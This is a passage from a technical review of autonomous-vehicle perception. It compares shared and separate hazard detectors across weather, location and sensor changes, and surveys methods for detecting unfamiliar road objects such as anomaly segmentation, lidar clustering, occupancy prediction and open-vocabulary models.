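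Adding a second sensor made a much bigger difference. Keeping only the lidar detections that were near a detection from a separately trained camera detector raised the stroller score from 8.7% to 31.6% and the score for children to 5.3%. Lidar often returns too few points to tell a stroller from something else of its size, and sharing a network cannot recover the missing detail.

The two separate detectors also beat TransFusion, a single network that combines camera and lidar data, with a mean score of 43.6% against 39.8%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to TransFusion, which had to use half-resolution images to fit into memory, and the paper suggests that full resolution and more tuning could help. Still, adding a second network produced the largest gain for rare classes in these experiments.

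In many of the remaining errors, the detectors confused a rare class with a more common, related one. They most often mislabeled emergency vehicles as cars, and children and police officers as adults. A planner can still avoid a mislabeled object, so the paper also reports a score that gives partial credit for such mistakes. The highest such score for children was still only 25.8%, from TransFusion with the same camera filter added.

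### Adding a hazard without disturbing the others

Developers often want to add a class to a network that already works. One way is to freeze the backbone and the existing heads, so that their parameters no longer change, and train only a new head. With an ordinary backbone and parallel heads, the old outputs don't change at all. But the new head can use only the features the backbone already produces, so if the backbone discards colour, a new school-bus head can't use colour to detect school buses.

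An adapter is a compromise, a small trainable addition to a frozen network. One widely used kind, LoRA, replaces a frozen table of parameters *W* with

$$W+BA$$

where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the adapter trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Engineers set *B* to zero at the start, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. As training proceeds, however, the adapter changes the features that reach every later head. A developer can avoid that by running the backbone twice, once with the adapter for the new class and once without it for the others, but this gives up much of the computing time that sharing saved.

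Aburaddaha, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found in *SceneMiner* that freezing can fail even when the frozen parameters never change. Their network searches driving recordings for difficult scenes. One head forecasts how road users will move, another assigns 20 tags such as "rainy" or "bus", and a third estimates risk. The tag and risk heads use a pool of features that includes the motion head's internal output.

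They replaced the motion head with a stronger one while keeping the tag and risk heads frozen. The mean forecast error fell from 17.89 m to 2.17 m, but the other two heads became much worse:

| Version | Forecast error | Tag score | Risk correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 17.89 m | 0.260 | +0.39 |
| New motion head, other heads frozen | 2.17 m | 0.147 | −0.19 |
| New parts start at zero, no strict freeze | 2.08 m | 0.198 | +0.22 |
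| New parts start at zero, strict freeze | 2.03 m | 0.261 | +0.39 |

(The tag score is F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, here averaged over the tags. The risk correlation compares the head's estimate with a score calculated from distances, times to collision and the number of pedestrians and riders nearby.)

The frozen heads still did the same calculation, but their inputs were unlike those they were trained on. The fix was to start every new part at zero, which left the pooled features unchanged, and then freeze everything that could change them later. That left 102,031 trainable parameters out of about 3 billion. This did not reduce forecasting accuracy here, though the original forecasts were so poor that even a tiny trainable part could improve them greatly.

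The experiment used one dataset, and its heads produce tags and a risk score rather than detections of individual hazards. The failure also depends on one head's output feeding the others, so a developer who adds a school-bus head beside a pedestrian head, with the backbone frozen, would not encounter it. Unified perception and end-to-end driving networks are more exposed because they pass features from one part to the next. Engineers working on those designs would have to retest the pedestrian output as well as check that the pedestrian parameters are unchanged.

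### Shared networks against separate ones

Developers choosing between the designs would want to compare one network trained on all the tasks with the same network trained on each task alone. Recent driving papers often compare their network with other published networks instead. *AurigaNet* (Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani, 2026) presents a network with a shared encoder (a backbone plus layers that combine its features) and separate heads for objects, drivable road and lanes, trained on 70,000 images from the public dataset BDD100K. Its mean average precision for objects is 47.6%, against 42.5% for YOLOv5s, which only detects objects. But the two networks differ in more than the number of tasks, and Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani did not train AurigaNet on object detection alone.

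How AurigaNet compares with two older shared networks depends on the measure. Its detection rate is 75.9%, well below YOLOP's 89.2% and HybridNets' 92.8%, but its average precision is higher than theirs. The object comparison covers only vehicles, so it does not show how well the networks detect strollers or debris.

Natan and Miura (2022), in *Towards Compact Autonomous Driving Perception with Balanced Learning and Multi-sensor Fusion*, come closer to comparing a shared network with a collection of models. Their network labels the pixels of camera images and the points of lidar scans, estimates depth and produces a view from above in one pass. They compared it with a combination of single-task and multi-task models on three simulated datasets and one real one, and report that the shared network performed better with far fewer parameters. Its smaller size makes this stronger evidence for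 sharing, but the models also differed in architecture, and the tasks cover whole scenes instead of rare hazards.

None of these studies compares separate and shared networks at equal total computing power. Nor does *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, where every CenterPoint version has a shared backbone. Such a comparison could shift the results toward either design. If each task gets a full-size network, the separate design has more total capacity, which may explain any advantage it shows. If the total is fixed, each separate network has to be small. AurigaNet has 9.09 million parameters, so three separate networks with the same total would have about 3 million each, and twenty per-hazard detectors would have about 450,000 each. Parameters are only a rough guide to computing power, but the difference gives an idea of how much a shared backbone could lose to conflict between classes and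 still outperform separate networks.

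## Which design holds up better when weather, place or sensors change?

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on recordings much like their training data. A car trained to detect pedestrians in Munich in June may later have to detect them in Los Angeles, or in Munich in fog. Researchers studying such changes have mostly tested narrower choices than separate detectors or one integrated network, such as whether to tailor a detector to one class, train a separate network for each kind of weather, or share a backbone among several tasks.

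### Pedestrian detectors in a new city

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, 2020) trained pedestrian detectors on one public dataset and tested them on another. Three of their datasets come from car cameras. Caltech holds ten hours of video from Los Angeles, with 13,674 labelled people, only 1,273 of them unique. CityPersons covers 27 cities in and around Germany, with 19,238 people in its 2,975 training images. EuroCity Persons (ECP) covers 31 cities in 12 countries, with 201,323 people in its daytime images. Two more datasets, CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian, include web and surveillance camera images, so they show people in more varied settings.

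The study measures the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians that a detector fails to find. It averages this rate over reporting thresholds that give between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. The figures below are percentages and cover only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Arrows point from the training set to the test set.

| Detector | Tailored to pedestrians? | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech | Caltech → Caltech | Caltech → CityPersons |
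|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, adapted | Yes | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain | No | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.4 |
| CSP | Yes | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet | Yes | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | No | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |

BGCNet missed the fewest pedestrians on familiar data, but Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest on unfamiliar data. Both use the HRNet backbone, so it doesn't explain the reversal. Hasan and colleagues blame design choices that suit one dataset too closely, such as fixed template boxes and fixed proportions for a person.

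The two versions of Faster R-CNN give the most direct test of this explanation, because they differ only in the adaptations for pedestrians. When trained on CityPersons, the adapted version did better than the other on CityPersons but worse on Caltech. When trained on Caltech, it did better on both. Adapting a detector to pedestrians therefore doesn't always make it worse in a new place, although every detector trained on Caltech did so badly that the second comparison may not mean much.

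Cascade R-CNN has a general architecture, and the paper calls it a "general object detector", but in these experiments it was trained only on pedestrians. That makes it a per-hazard detector, like CSP and BGCNet. The study tests how closely engineers should tailor a detector to a class and a dataset. It isn't evidence for an integrated network, because it doesn't test whether to train one network on pedestrians, buses and cyclists together.

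CSP's results on ECP also complicate the explanation. With HRNet as its backbone, CSP missed 19.4% of pedestrians on ECP after training on ECP, compared with 6.9% for Cascade R-CNN. After training on CityPersons, it missed 19.6%. Changing the training dataset barely raised CSP's miss rate because the rate was already high. Its settings may suit CityPersons too closely, as the paper argues, but a poorly configured training run would produce the same results.

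Broader training data made a larger difference than the choice of detector. After training on ECP, Cascade R-CNN missed 8.1% of pedestrians on Caltech and CSP missed 10.4%. Training Cascade R-CNN on Wider Pedestrian first, and then on ECP, cut its miss rate to 2.5%, compared with about 0.9% for people. On CityPersons, the same two-step training reduced its miss rate from 10.9% to 9.7%. The order seems to matter, since merging ECP with both broader datasets left the rate at 10.9%.

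In the follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), Hasan, Liao and colleagues gave CSP the same two-step training. CSP then missed 9.8% on CityPersons, which almost closed the gap there, but it still missed 8.6% on Caltech. When both detectors also trained on CityPersons at the end, CSP did slightly better on that dataset, missing 7.1% against 7.5%. So tailoring can still help if a developer has recordings from the place where the car will drive. A robotaxi company that records in a city before opening there is closer to this case than to the cross-dataset tests.

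In the follow-up, Hasan and colleagues also replaced HRNet, a convolutional network, with the newer Swin Transformer. After training on CityPersons, Swin missed fewer pedestrians than HRNet on ECP (14.8% against 17.4%). After training on CrowdHuman, it missed many more on Caltech (10.1% against 3.4%). They suggest that researchers had not yet tuned transformers as thoroughly as convolutional networks. Transformers have since become common backbones, including in two of the 2026 studies below, so this comparison may be out of date.

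### Separate networks for each kind of weather

If the work is divided by weather instead of by hazard, with one network for fog and another for snow, each network still has to detect pedestrians, lorries and school buses, so training on one class can still interfere with another. Splitting the data by weather also leaves each network with fewer examples of rare classes. If a dataset has 50 images of wheelchairs spread evenly over seven kinds of weather, each network gets about seven.

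This division can avoid conflict between clear and foggy examples of the same class. In *AW-MoE*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a conflict in K-Radar, a dataset of lidar, radar and camera recordings from real fog, rain, sleet and snow. They took L4DR, an existing lidar-radar detector, and trained it further on one kind of weather at a time. Each version improved in the weather it was trained on and got worse in the others.

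Their own system is a mixture of experts, a network in which a small router chooses which of several specialised parts to run. The router classifies the weather from a camera image and selects one of seven weather experts, which share a backbone but have their own further layers and heads. Average precision on cars rose from 78.0% with L4DR to 83.9%, and from 60.1% to 72.9% in sleet, but under a stricter test of how well the boxes fit, the sleet score fell from 46.2% to 43.3%. Only one expert runs at a time, so the computing per frame barely changes. However, the new system has 143 million parameters, against 60 million for L4DR, and also uses new ways of augmenting the training data, so specialisation may not explain the whole gain.

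The experts also depend on what the network learns from all weather together. Lin and colleagues first trained a single branch on all the data, froze the shared backbone, made seven copies of the branch, and then specialised the copies. When they skipped the initial training on all the data, average precision was 74.9%, lower than that of the unspecialised L4DR. This favours learning from all the data before specialising, at least when some kinds of weather have few examples.

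Routing errors can greatly reduce precision. Lin and colleagues also tried a router that used lidar points instead of camera images, and it correctly classified only 51.9% of fog frames. Average precision in fog fell from 95.3% to 11.4%, a much larger drop than expected if half the frames still reached the right expert. Perhaps the other experts produced confident false detections in fog, or the fog expert was trained on wrongly sorted frames. The same router correctly classified only 12.0% of overcast frames, yet average precision in overcast weather fell by less than one point, presumably because an expert for clear weather also works well under cloud.

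The camera-based router chose correctly 99% of the time, but it makes a detector that otherwise runs on lidar and radar depend on the camera. If dirt on the lens makes the router choose the wrong expert, the mistake affects detection of every hazard class that expert handles. K-Radar's scores cover only sedans, so the experiment doesn't show how such a mistake would affect pedestrian detection.

A simpler alternative is to train one network on a wider range of conditions. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested this for camera-based driving. Training on a single condition worked best close to that condition, with a score of 99.3% in one case. Adding a second condition raised a weak urban score from 60.6% to 70.1%, and broader training only slightly reduced accuracy on the original condition. A developer whose cars will drive in many places would probably accept that trade-off.

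### When several kinds of weather mix

Rain and fog often occur together. Five weather effects that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and few developers would have enough data to train a network for each one. A system of weather-specific networks therefore has to combine the networks it has.

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines six detectors. Five were each trained on one condition (rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves), and the sixth was trained on clear weather. All six detect the same four classes (pedestrians, vehicles, construction and nature) in simulated aerial images of a city. The 15 test sets mix the weather effects at different strengths.

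The fusion has two steps. For each detection, the system compares the detector's internal features with typical examples from that detector's own training data. It discards detections that look too unusual for their class. It then decides which detectors to trust for which classes, so that as many objects as possible receive a label without too many contradictions:

$$\max \sum_{\omega,c} A_{\omega,c}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{conflicts}\le \delta\sum_{\omega,c}A_{\omega,c}$$

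Here *A* is 1 if object *ω* receives label *c* and 0 otherwise. A conflict is an object with two different labels, and *δ* is the share of conflicts the designers will tolerate. If an object still has two labels at the end, the method keeps the one from the most confident detector. The method comes from *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025), but the earlier version needed hand-written clues, such as whether a pedestrian's box lay on the street.

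Averaged over the 15 test sets, the best single detector had an F1 score of 0.55. The fused detectors reached 0.63 or 0.64, depending on how the system solved the problem. On the hardest set, fusion raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.34. A simple vote, which gives each object the label chosen by most of the detectors that found it, also averaged 0.64. The more elaborate method did better than voting only when Leiva and colleagues made three detectors give the same wrong label. When they did this to 90% of objects, the score fell to 0.35 for voting and 0.42 for the more elaborate method.

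These gains are less impressive than they look. Before fusion, Leiva and colleagues removed every detection that matched no real object, which a car can't do because it has no record of which objects are real. This removes many of the false alarms that running six detectors would produce. They also never trained one detector on all six conditions. The study therefore shows that six specialists together beat one specialist in mixed weather, but not that they beat one network trained on the same data, let alone one with six times the computing power.

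A second test in the same paper, which kept the false alarms, fused a colour-camera detector with an infrared one on real aerial images of vehicles. Voting found 58.8% of the vehicles, against 55.8% for the infrared detector alone, but precision fell from 87.1% to 78.5% and the F1 score dropped slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. The new method, which resolves conflicting labels, did no better because the two detectors almost never labelled the same object differently.

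A single network can also handle mixed weather by blending specialized experts. *C2FXNet* (2026) estimates how well the scene matches each of several conditions and uses those estimates to weight the experts' features when combining them. A training penalty discourages the network from relying on only a few experts. In rain and fog, such a network could use the experts for both conditions and produce one list of objects, with no need to merge two lists.

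### Can a shared backbone make every output fail at once?

If fog distorts the features from a shared backbone, the distortion reaches every head. Suppose each head gives the score

$$s_k=w_k\cdot h+b_k$$

where *h* is the list of features, and *w* and *b* are the head's own parameters. If fog changes the features by *d*, each score changes by *w·d*. With *w* = (1, 0) for pedestrians and (1, 1) for buses, a change of (−2, 0) lowers both scores by 2. A change of (0, −2) lowers only the bus score. So heads that rely on the same features tend to fail together, while a head that uses different features may be unaffected.

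Separate backbones remove this link, but the networks still receive the same images. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, no camera network can detect her. The networks may also share weaknesses if engineers trained them on the same clear-weather recordings.

Shaffee and Reda (2026), in *RobuMTL*, come closest to a direct test. They trained a shared network on four tasks, and separate networks with the same Swin backbone on each task alone. The tasks were labelling every pixel, estimating which way surfaces face, finding the most noticeable part of the image, and labelling body parts. The images were everyday photographs with artificial rain, snow, fog, noise or blur, so none of this shows how well cars detect hazards. The table compares networks that trained only on clean images with separate networks that also trained on the degraded ones. The losses follow from the scores in the paper:

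| Task | Loss with separate networks | Loss with one shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel labels | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| Surface direction | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Most noticeable part | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Body parts | 9.9% | 11.5% |

All four outputs got worse on degraded images in both designs. The shared network was on average 1.8% behind the separate ones on both clean and degraded images, so bad weather didn't widen the gap. The four separate networks also needed about 3.4 times as much computing, so a comparison with equal computing could easily favour sharing. On a second dataset, of indoor scenes, the gap was larger. A shared network with ordinary adapters was 3.2% behind the separate networks, and one trained with PCGrad, which removes conflicts between gradients, was 8.3% behind.

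In the mixed rain and fog test, one of the four separate networks failed while the other three still worked. Its error in surface direction reached 105.9 degrees, which is worse than guessing. A shared network with ordinary adapters had an error of 23.0 degrees on the same task. Averaged over the other three tasks, it did about 1% worse than the separate networks. Sharing may have protected the weakest task, but a single failure like this could also come from a problem in training.

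Shaffee and Reda then added a small adapter for each kind of degradation to the shared network, with a selector that chooses among them. This version beat the separate networks by 2.8% on degraded images and used 31 million parameters, compared with their 113 million. The separate networks had no adapters, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from sharing and how much from specialising by weather. The result does suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit without a full network for each task or kind of weather.

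*SHIFT* (2022) found that sharing a network between tasks can even help when conditions change. It trained networks on 5,000 simulated driving images from clear days and tested them under other conditions. Some combinations of tasks made the network more robust than training on one task alone. Adding instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, usually helped most. Sharing may help because features useful for several tasks depend less on details that only occur on clear days. Performance still fell considerably under the changed conditions.

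The choice of architecture may matter more than the number of tasks. *RESBev* (2026) tested four networks that turn camera images into a map of the road seen from above. In the heaviest artificial snow, BEVFormer kept 52% of its clear-weather score, while LSS, an older network, kept 14%. That gap is much larger than the 1.8% loss from sharing in Shaffee and Reda's experiment.

These scores don't measure whether the outputs fail in the same frames. If a pedestrian head and a bus head each fail in 10% of foggy frames, their averages are the same whether or not those failures coincide. *MSC-Bench* (2025) covers 16 kinds of sensor corruption, but it evaluates six object-detection models and four map-building models, each on its own task. A direct test would run a shared network and separate networks on the same degraded recordings and count how often several outputs fail in the same frame.

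## What happens when an object belongs to no trained class?

A detector may have no label for an object such as a mattress in the lane. It can then give the object a familiar label, or treat it as background and not report it to the planner. This problem differs from that of a pedestrian in fog, who looks different but still has a label. It also differs from that of rare labeled classes, such as strollers, for which more examples can help.

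### A wrong label or no report

Suppose a network knows three classes, and a mattress standing on its edge scores 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The softmax function turns the scores *f* into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

"Car" gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or about 94%. The network has to divide 100% of the probability among three classes, all of them wrong.

Separate yes-or-no detectors don't have this constraint. If the car, pedestrian and cyclist detectors each give the mattress a score of −3, each outputs a probability of about 5%. None of them registers a detection, so the planner's input shows an empty lane.

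Either design can mislabel an unfamiliar object or miss it entirely. Many multi-class detectors also have an output for background. If background scores 5 in the first example, it gets 72% and "car" only 26%, so the detector doesn't report the mattress. A separate car detector that gives the mattress a score of 4 reports a car with 98% confidence. A wrong label is usually safer than a missed object, since the planner still receives a detection. But it can lead to a wrong predicted path, as it did in the Tempe crash.

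Researchers have found both failures in real detectors. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, placed objects such as chairs and a surfboard on roads and recorded them with a 128-beam lidar. The networks they tested tended to label these objects confidently as familiar classes. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, studied a camera detector trained on 80 everyday classes. Its confidence scores separated known objects from background well, but the scores for unknown objects largely overlapped with those for background. On average, scores would have to shift by 0.530 for the known-object distribution to match the background distribution, but by only 0.126 for the unknown-object distribution to match it.

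### The energy score

The softmax probability depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards how high they are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information in a single number called the energy:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The full definition of energy includes a temperature, which is set to 1 here. Training on familiar examples raises the score of the correct class, which lowers the energy, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

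| Object | Scores for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Softmax probability of "car" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | −4.1 |
| Clear car | 10, 1, 0 | 99.98% | −10.0 |
| Half-hidden car | 10, 7, 6 | 94% | −10.1 |

The mattress and the half-hidden car have the same softmax probability because their scores differ by the same amount, 6, in every class. An energy threshold of −7 would flag the mattress and accept both cars.

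Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on small photographs, not driving scenes. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Unfamiliar images also passed 51.0% of the time with the softmax probability and 33.0% of the time with the energy score. Further training on a large set of unrelated images cut the energy score's rate to 3.3%, though the benefit probably depends on how varied those images are.

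The energy score can't distinguish an unfamiliar object from an empty road. Three scores of −3 give an energy of +1.9, which is very high, but bare tarmac could produce the same scores, so a car needs other evidence that an object is there.

### How ordinary detectors did on CODA

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA*, an early large test of this problem for driving. They collected 1,500 street scenes from three public datasets and labelled 5,937 hazardous objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and traffic cones. More than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that common driving datasets don't label.

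The main score is the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well its boxes fit. An object counts as found even if the detector gives it the wrong label. The best standard detector, RetinaNet trained on the BDD100K dataset, scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's own validation images. Even at the loosest requirement, it found only 23.2% of the objects. An "open-world" detector called ORE, which can label an object "unknown", scored 3.4% on the novel classes.

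This score ignores false alarms because CODA labels only the difficult objects, so a correct box around an ordinary car would count as one. But ignoring false alarms favours detectors that output many boxes. After training on another dataset, RetinaNet produced 86 boxes per image and scored 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN produced 21 and scored 8.3%. When each could report only ten boxes, they scored 5.4% and 5.5%.

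Nekrasov and colleagues also point out that some of CODA's objects, such as cones and barriers, may appear in the training images, so they aren't strictly new to the detector. A similar collection, *OpenAD* (2024), marks whether each object's category appeared in the training data. It labels 6,597 unusual objects, including open manhole covers and tangled wires on the ground, and 13,164 common ones, across 206 classes.

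CODA's 2022 scores are old, but newer work often reports results on other tests. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, show CODA scenes only as example images.

### Open-set detection

An open-set detector labels familiar objects as usual and puts a box marked "unknown" around anything else that looks like an object. To do this it needs a measure of objectness, the likelihood that a box contains some object of any class. Zhang and colleagues obtain one from an ordinary detector without retraining it. They take the features *z* that the detector computes for each box and divide their total size by the number of active (positive) features:

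$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert_1}{\lVert z\rVert_0}$$

For example, features of 3, 0, 1 and 0 would give a value of 4/2 = 2. Objects tend to produce higher values than background, even if the detector never trained on their class. Some small fragments and boxes at the edge of the image also do, so a second small program combines this value with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. This program trains in minutes on a few hundred images.

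They tested the method on 890 everyday photographs with 1,853 labelled unknown objects. It found 39.2% of them, while four earlier methods found between 9.6% and 37.6%. It also gave unknown objects a familiar label far less often, 308 times against 881 to 4,131. (One object can attract several boxes, so these counts can exceed the number of objects.)

These results don't show that the method could run in a car. The test accepts up to 100 boxes per image, though the average image contains only about two unknown objects. A car that braked for dozens of false boxes would be unusable. *CODE* (2026) uses average precision as its main measure for unknown objects, so false alarms lower the score.

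Open-set detectors also depend on the boxes that the underlying detector proposes. A puddle has no clear outline to put a box around, and a cable lying diagonally across the lane fills very little of its box. A plastic bag is an object like any other, so a good open-set detector will report it, but the label "unknown" doesn't indicate to the planner whether the bag is safe to drive over.

### Anomaly segmentation

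Anomaly segmentation scores every pixel by how poorly it fits the known classes, so it needs no bounding box. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) starts from a network that labels each pixel with a class such as road, car or building. A pixel's first score is 1 minus the probability of its most likely class. A small added branch then processes the suspicious areas in more detail and outlines the anomalies. The original network stays frozen, so its normal labels don't change.

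The branch needs examples of anomalies to train on. Researchers often paste objects from unrelated photographs onto street scenes, but a network can then learn to spot the foreign texture and still miss a traffic cone in the middle of the lane. Mu and colleagues instead moved objects already in street scenes onto the road, producing over 6,000 images. Adding these to the training data raised average precision on the RoadAnomaly test from 92.1% to 94.1%.

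They also compare their results with published scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with separate tests for unusual objects of all sizes and for small obstacles on the road. The table shows their method alongside PEBAL, UEM, OoDDINO and PixOOD. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels.

| Method | Unusual objects: average precision | Unusual objects: false-alarm rate | Road obstacles: average precision | Road obstacles: false-alarm rate |
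|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 0.10% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.30% |
| Mu and colleagues (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

Progress since 2022 has been very fast, but a low false-alarm rate per pixel can still mean many false objects. A rate of 0.07% is about 1,450 pixels in a 1920-by-1080 image. A 30 cm box 50 m away covers about 12 by 12 pixels if the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, so the falsely flagged pixels could form ten such boxes. Many of these pixels may instead be scattered or lie along the edges of real objects, which would do less harm.

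The ranking also changes from test to test. On Lost and Found, a set of images with many very small obstacles, PixOOD had an average precision of 93.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 77.8% and 11.6% for the method of Mu and colleagues. They attribute the gap to their method's reliance on scene layout, which helps less with tiny, isolated objects. The method also flagged a carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies in other images.

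A flat sheet of grey cardboard or a cable a few pixels wide may match the road too well to stand out. Water is unpredictable because a puddle can look like dark tarmac or a patch of sky. A plastic bag stands out clearly, so the method will flag it just as it would a rock.

### From flagged points to whole objects

In lidar tests, a method can score much better on individual points than on whole objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains an anomaly output on artificial obstacles, made by raising random patches of road in the lidar data. On the hidden test set that Nekrasov and colleagues created, the method reached an average precision of 61.3% on individual points, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of normal points. But after the software grouped the flagged points into objects, it found only about 26% of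 the real ones.

An older method that flags points with low scores for every known class also found about 26%. If the published scores follow their usual definitions, however, it reported about 2,300 false objects for every 100 real ones, compared with about 38 for the new method. Some of these false alarms may be real objects with badly drawn outlines, since an outline that matches poorly normally counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

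The objects in this dataset are hard to detect because most are less than a metre high and return fewer than 50 lidar points on average. Performance also depends heavily on the training examples. When the network trained only on unlabelled things already in the recordings, such as bins, parking meters and lamps, its average precision on the validation set was 2.1%, compared with 74.2% for the full method. The network apparently learned to find more bins and lamps rather than unfamiliar objects in general, because the training shapes were few and repetitive.

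### Lidar clustering

A simpler approach needs no training examples. It removes the lidar points that belong to the ground and groups the remaining points into clusters. A cluster in the lane means an object is there, even if the system can't identify it.

The clustering method in *CODA* compares the points hit by neighbouring laser beams. It puts two points in the same cluster when the angle between the longer beam and the line joining the points exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose two beams are 0.2° apart and hit points 20.0 m and 20.1 m away. The angle is about 35°, so the points probably lie on the same surface. If the second point is 25 m away, the angle is only 0.8°, which suggests a gap between two objects.

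Li and colleagues combined this clustering with camera networks that remove background and familiar objects. On the part of CODA that comes from KITTI, the combination found 45% of large unusual objects and 24% of medium-sized ones. Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 8% and 7%. The comparison is uneven because only the combination had lidar, but it suggests that a system can use measured shape to detect objects outside its trained classes.

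The tool was built to help people find rare objects in recordings. It flagged roughly 100,000 of a million scenes, but people kept only 1,057, or about 1% of those flagged, as containing an object that met the criteria. People reviewing recordings can discard the false alarms later, but a car has to decide immediately whether to respond to each one.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, runs clustering alongside a trained detector by default. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the CenterPoint detector finds familiar classes in the lidar data. Clustering removes the ground, then removes points that match a stored map of the surroundings, groups the remaining points and keeps the clusters that lie on mapped lanes. Both methods send their objects to one tracker. A cluster can start a new track on its own, so a mattress can enter the list of objects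 without a label. The tracker doesn't rely on the cluster's size or orientation, since a few points on the near side of an object give little information about either.

Autoware also sends the points left after ground removal directly to the planner, so the planner has some evidence of an object even if its points never form a cluster.

Ground removal is the main weakness. Li and colleagues remove ground-level points partly to discard insignificant objects such as tin cans and small branches, but this would also delete a flat steel plate. Nekrasov and colleagues describe such methods as sensitive to their settings and prone to missing small objects. Standing water and holes are also a problem because neither leaves points above the ground to cluster.

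A thin cable may return no lidar points. If a lidar's beams are 0.35° apart vertically, they are about 18 cm apart at 30 m, so a 2 cm cable hanging across the road will usually fall between two beams. A harmless plastic bag can be mistaken for a hazard, because its cluster can look much like a rock's. Rain can also form clusters, and Autoware has a filter for them in its versions that combine cameras with lidar.

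### Occupancy prediction

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small blocks and uses a network to estimate the probability that each one is filled. The planner then avoids filled blocks without needing to know what fills them. Unlike clustering, the network can work from cameras alone, and it can estimate the hidden far side of an object. (Autoware's occupancy grid has a narrower purpose: it marks blind spots from which someone could emerge.)

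Block size limits how finely occupancy can represent objects. An area 80 m long, 80 m wide and 6.4 m high holds 640,000 blocks with 40 cm sides. Halving the sides to 20 cm raises the total to 5.12 million, which requires more computing. A 1 cm cable running through a 40 cm block fills about 0.05% of it. If the training labels mark that block as empty, the network learns to ignore cables. If they mark it as filled, the planner has to avoid a block forty times as wide as the cable.

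Flat debris poses a similar problem because it shares a block with the road surface. Water does too, and a flooded road can look like ordinary free space. A plastic bag fills its block as a rock does, so the network can't tell them apart unless it also predicts what each block contains.

An occupancy network doesn't need a label for each kind of object, but it still has to be trained. Developers often derive its training labels from lidar, and any gaps in the lidar data then carry over to the network. It may also estimate unfamiliar shapes badly if the training recordings contain few of them.

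### Naming objects from text

None of these methods can identify an object as a mattress. An open-vocabulary detector can, because it compares image regions with written descriptions. A model trained on captioned pictures converts each region and each phrase into a list of numbers, and the detector labels the region with the phrase whose list is most similar to the region's. Engineers can add "mattress" by typing the word, without drawing boxes around mattresses in training images.

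However, an object missing from the typed list can still get the wrong label or none. Accuracy is also a problem. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) tests the approach on nuScenes and attributes its baseline's low score to the difficulty of the task. The models that searched SearchAD using text descriptions also scored poorly, especially on small objects.

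Yan and Elger (2026) use text for a narrower purpose, to reduce false alarms. Their system, described in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, outlines the whole road and looks for gaps where the network didn't recognise road surface. It crops each gap from the image and passes it to CLIP, a model that matches images to text. If CLIP matches the crop to one of 19 familiar classes with more than 80% confidence, the system gives the area an anomaly score of only 0.05. Otherwise the score is 0.99.

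This should remove many false alarms caused by ordinary cars and pedestrians. But if the network mistakes a puddle or a flat board for road, there is no gap, so CLIP never receives the object. A real hazard would also be missed if CLIP confidently misclassified it.

A larger vision-language model (VLM) can describe and reason about a whole scene, so it could plausibly distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a rock, and Waymo already uses a VLM for some rare situations. But even a good VLM can't describe a cable that the camera doesn't resolve, and an image may not show whether a bag is empty. Mu and colleagues argue that such models also lack an explicit way to determine position, such as whether a cone is on the pavement or in the lane. Their argument mainly concerns models like CLIP and may apply less to newer VLMs.

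Processing time is another constraint. Mu and colleagues list one method that passes suspicious areas to a second large model and takes 0.28 seconds per frame. Their own single network takes 0.07 seconds, but on a different graphics card. At 100 km/h, a car travels 7.7 m while the first method processes a frame and 2.0 m while the single network does.

### Does the choice between separate and integrated detectors still matter?

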